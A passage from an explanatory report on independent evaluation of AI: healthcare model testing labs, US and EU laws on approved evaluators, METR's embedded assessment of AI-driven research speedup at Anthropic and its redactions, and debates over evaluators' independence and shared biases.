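Anderson says CHAI had assumed its members would most value tests before buying a model, but they cared more about monitoring models already in use. One large hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee only a handful of models.

An executive who worked closely with CHAI and spoke anonymously to Fierce Healthcare blames the group's leaders, saying they rushed to announce products before members had agreed on a shared goal and communicated poorly when plans changed. Critics outside the group, including the investment firm a16z, had objected from the start that large companies would gain control over which AI products reached the market.

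The officials' article appeared months after CHAI had given up the labs, so it can't have caused that decision. The change of government may still have mattered, since the Biden administration had publicly supported the idea. Anderson's explanation fits the October meeting, where nobody could say who would reliably pay, though he also has an interest in describing the failure as a response to members' wishes. No rule required developers to use the labs or required hospitals to ask for the labs' results, so the network needed willing customers from the start.

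The projects that followed are much smaller. BeeKeeper AI agreed to test heart failure models in a secure computing environment, using data from two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a lab for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. Because these projects focus on one area of medicine, they don't need experts in everything from X-rays to billing. URAC and the Consumer Technology Association have started certification programmes in which companies align their practices with agreed standards, but this certification doesn't replace testing a model on patients' data.

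### US law in December 2026

Several US states have passed laws on outside evaluators, and members of Congress have proposed more. The table covers the main laws and bills. "Frontier" developers are those that build the most capable general-purpose models.

| Measure | Status | Who approves labs | Who picks the lab | Is testing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The company | No |
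| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | The same agency registers auditors | The company | No, but auditors must register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | The company | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Nobody | The developer | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not reported | Yes, twice a year for frontier models |
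| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Department of Commerce | Not reported | Yes, twice a year in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | The government | Not reported | Yes, before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Not needed, as evaluators work for the government | The government | Yes |

None of the state laws seems to assign evaluators to companies, so the table is based on the assumption that companies choose their own. The Connecticut bill number comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who describe a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. They also mention a Virginia law that commissions a study of IVOs and an Ohio bill that would let the attorney general license them.

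California will approve evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use them. Illinois requires the largest developers to pay for an audit but has no body to approve the auditors, who only have to be competent and financially independent of the developer. A developer subject to the Illinois requirement could choose an auditor that California has approved, and buyers could ask it to.

The California law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its approval criteria by January 2028. These must cover expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. The agency must also set out how it will suspend an IVO for problems such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. However, an IVO could still be lenient in the hope of repeat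 business, as car inspectors in New York were.

Companies may volunteer for an audit because it could help them in court. Under SB 813, an audit done to an approved standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case. Connecticut's pilot offers companies similar support. But this benefit also gives developers a reason to look for the evaluator most likely to pass them.

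AB 1405 adds a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which assess whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California laws because international standards are still developing and separate state rules could conflict, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. SB 813 partly addresses the objection by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for similar rules elsewhere. That would save companies money, but it would make California depend on whoever approved the other auditors.

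Most of these measures would do little to help a hospital choose a pneumonia model. The Illinois law and the two federal measures that Kalkar and colleagues describe concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as help with building biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this focus neglects the far more common harms that occur when ordinary organisations use AI.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

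The EU relies on notified bodies, organisations that a national authority has approved to check products before they go on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate from one notified body counts in every member state, and the developer normally chooses which body to use. This creates the same weakness as mutual recognition between accreditation bodies. The Act provides some protection by letting other member states object to a new notified body and letting the European Commission investigate one whose competence is in doubt.

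Many AI systems never go to a notified body. An X-ray model usually has to, because it is a medical device, but developers of most other systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, may assess their own products. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU negotiators have agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Until then, notified bodies will continue to check medical AI under the EU's older rules for medical devices.

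### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since September 2026, some AI companies have been bringing evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that month to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company can end the arrangement, because it is voluntary.

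The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published its minimum conditions a few days later. Besides the rules on pay and on using several evaluators described earlier, AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have:

- no owner or governor among the leading AI companies, and no other significant business with them
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors
- a direct line to the company's board
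- protection from lawsuits or lost funding if their findings are unwelcome

Companies could still remove sensitive information from a report, but only temporarily and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property. The forum regards embedded evaluation as an addition to other outside scrutiny, not a replacement.

Six employees of the non-profit METR now have this kind of access at Anthropic. Anthropic gave them equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture was already Anthropic's partner in selling Anthropic's AI to businesses, so it may not meet the forum's condition on other commercial ties.

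Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors plausibly satisfy AI companies' voluntary agreement with the White House, but not Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's latest assessment of Anthropic shows what access can reveal and how much a company can keep from readers. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company let it use its models for free.

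METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One of METR's main measures, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

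With access to Anthropic's private writing, METR could compare it with the company's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but it left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was less than twofold.

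In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

Readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind the main estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether it applies to every cut.

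METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

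### How a second lab could check a redacted report

A second lab can't repeat METR's analysis from the published version. It could compare Anthropic's public benchmark scores over time, but it would lack the internal data and the interviews. If it reached a different figure, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had used a worse method or seen less evidence.

METR's own results show how easily this could happen. When it included models from all developers in its index analysis, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If two labs had each published one of these figures, readers might have thought one lab was wrong.

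The best check would be to give a second evaluator the same access and have it record its conclusions before seeing METR's. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be especially useful. The forum encourages this by calling for several evaluators, but evaluators who work on different topics, as they do at OpenAI, don't check one another's work.

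A company that will admit only one evaluator could at least preserve the evidence. The evaluator could publish a hash of the unredacted report and its supporting files, and the company would have to keep the originals. A regulator or a second lab could later examine them and confirm that nobody had changed them. Under a modest version of this rule in California's SB 813, an independent verification organization (IVO) that redacts its annual report to the state has to describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years. The forum proposes a time limit on redactions, which would also allow a public check once the information had lost its commercial value.

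Interviews are harder to preserve, because a year later staff may remember things differently or may have left the company. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access. An embedded evaluator should therefore, wherever possible, base its conclusions on tests another lab could run, and say which conclusions depend on private conversations.

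### Whether evaluators are too alike

Even with full access, a second evaluator adds little if it shares the first one's assumptions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations share theirs. Their boards and advisers overlap. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Many also grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into preventing AI catastrophes. Bak-Coleman considers claims that AI is about to destroy humanity baseless, and so sees this shared outlook as a source of bias.

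Others worry that evaluators are too close to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and thinks Anthropic could take away any power METR has.

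*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics point to a METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it accepts no funding from frontier AI companies. It does receive free access and tokens from several of them. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and that former employees of these companies are well placed to test their models.

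These criticisms suggest opposite biases, since evaluators who expect a catastrophe may exaggerate a model's dangers and those with friends at the company may play them down. Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges shows that a particular METR finding was wrong, and METR's reports on Anthropic contain conclusions the company can't have welcomed. But a shared blind spot would be hard to find by reading reports, because every evaluator who had it would leave out the same thing.

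Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the risk of an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and AI company staff. If shared views gave the mistakes of 12 organisations a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula given earlier, those organisations would count as only about 2.8 independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a network could reduce it by recruiting evaluators with different funders, training and views about AI.

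Some of the alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, but a company has an obvious interest in finding fault with a rival. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients and come from outside the AI safety community, but they may want to sell other services to the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid IVOs from selling such services, and would bar individual evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their close family hold shares.

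Political and ideological bias is harder to measure than a shareholding. The network could look for it by giving evaluators with different outlooks the same transcripts, with the developer's name removed from half of them. If an evaluator judged the same behaviour more harshly or more leniently when the name was visible, that would be evidence of bias for or against that company. Consistent differences between groups of evaluators would show where their outlook affects their verdicts, though not which group was right.
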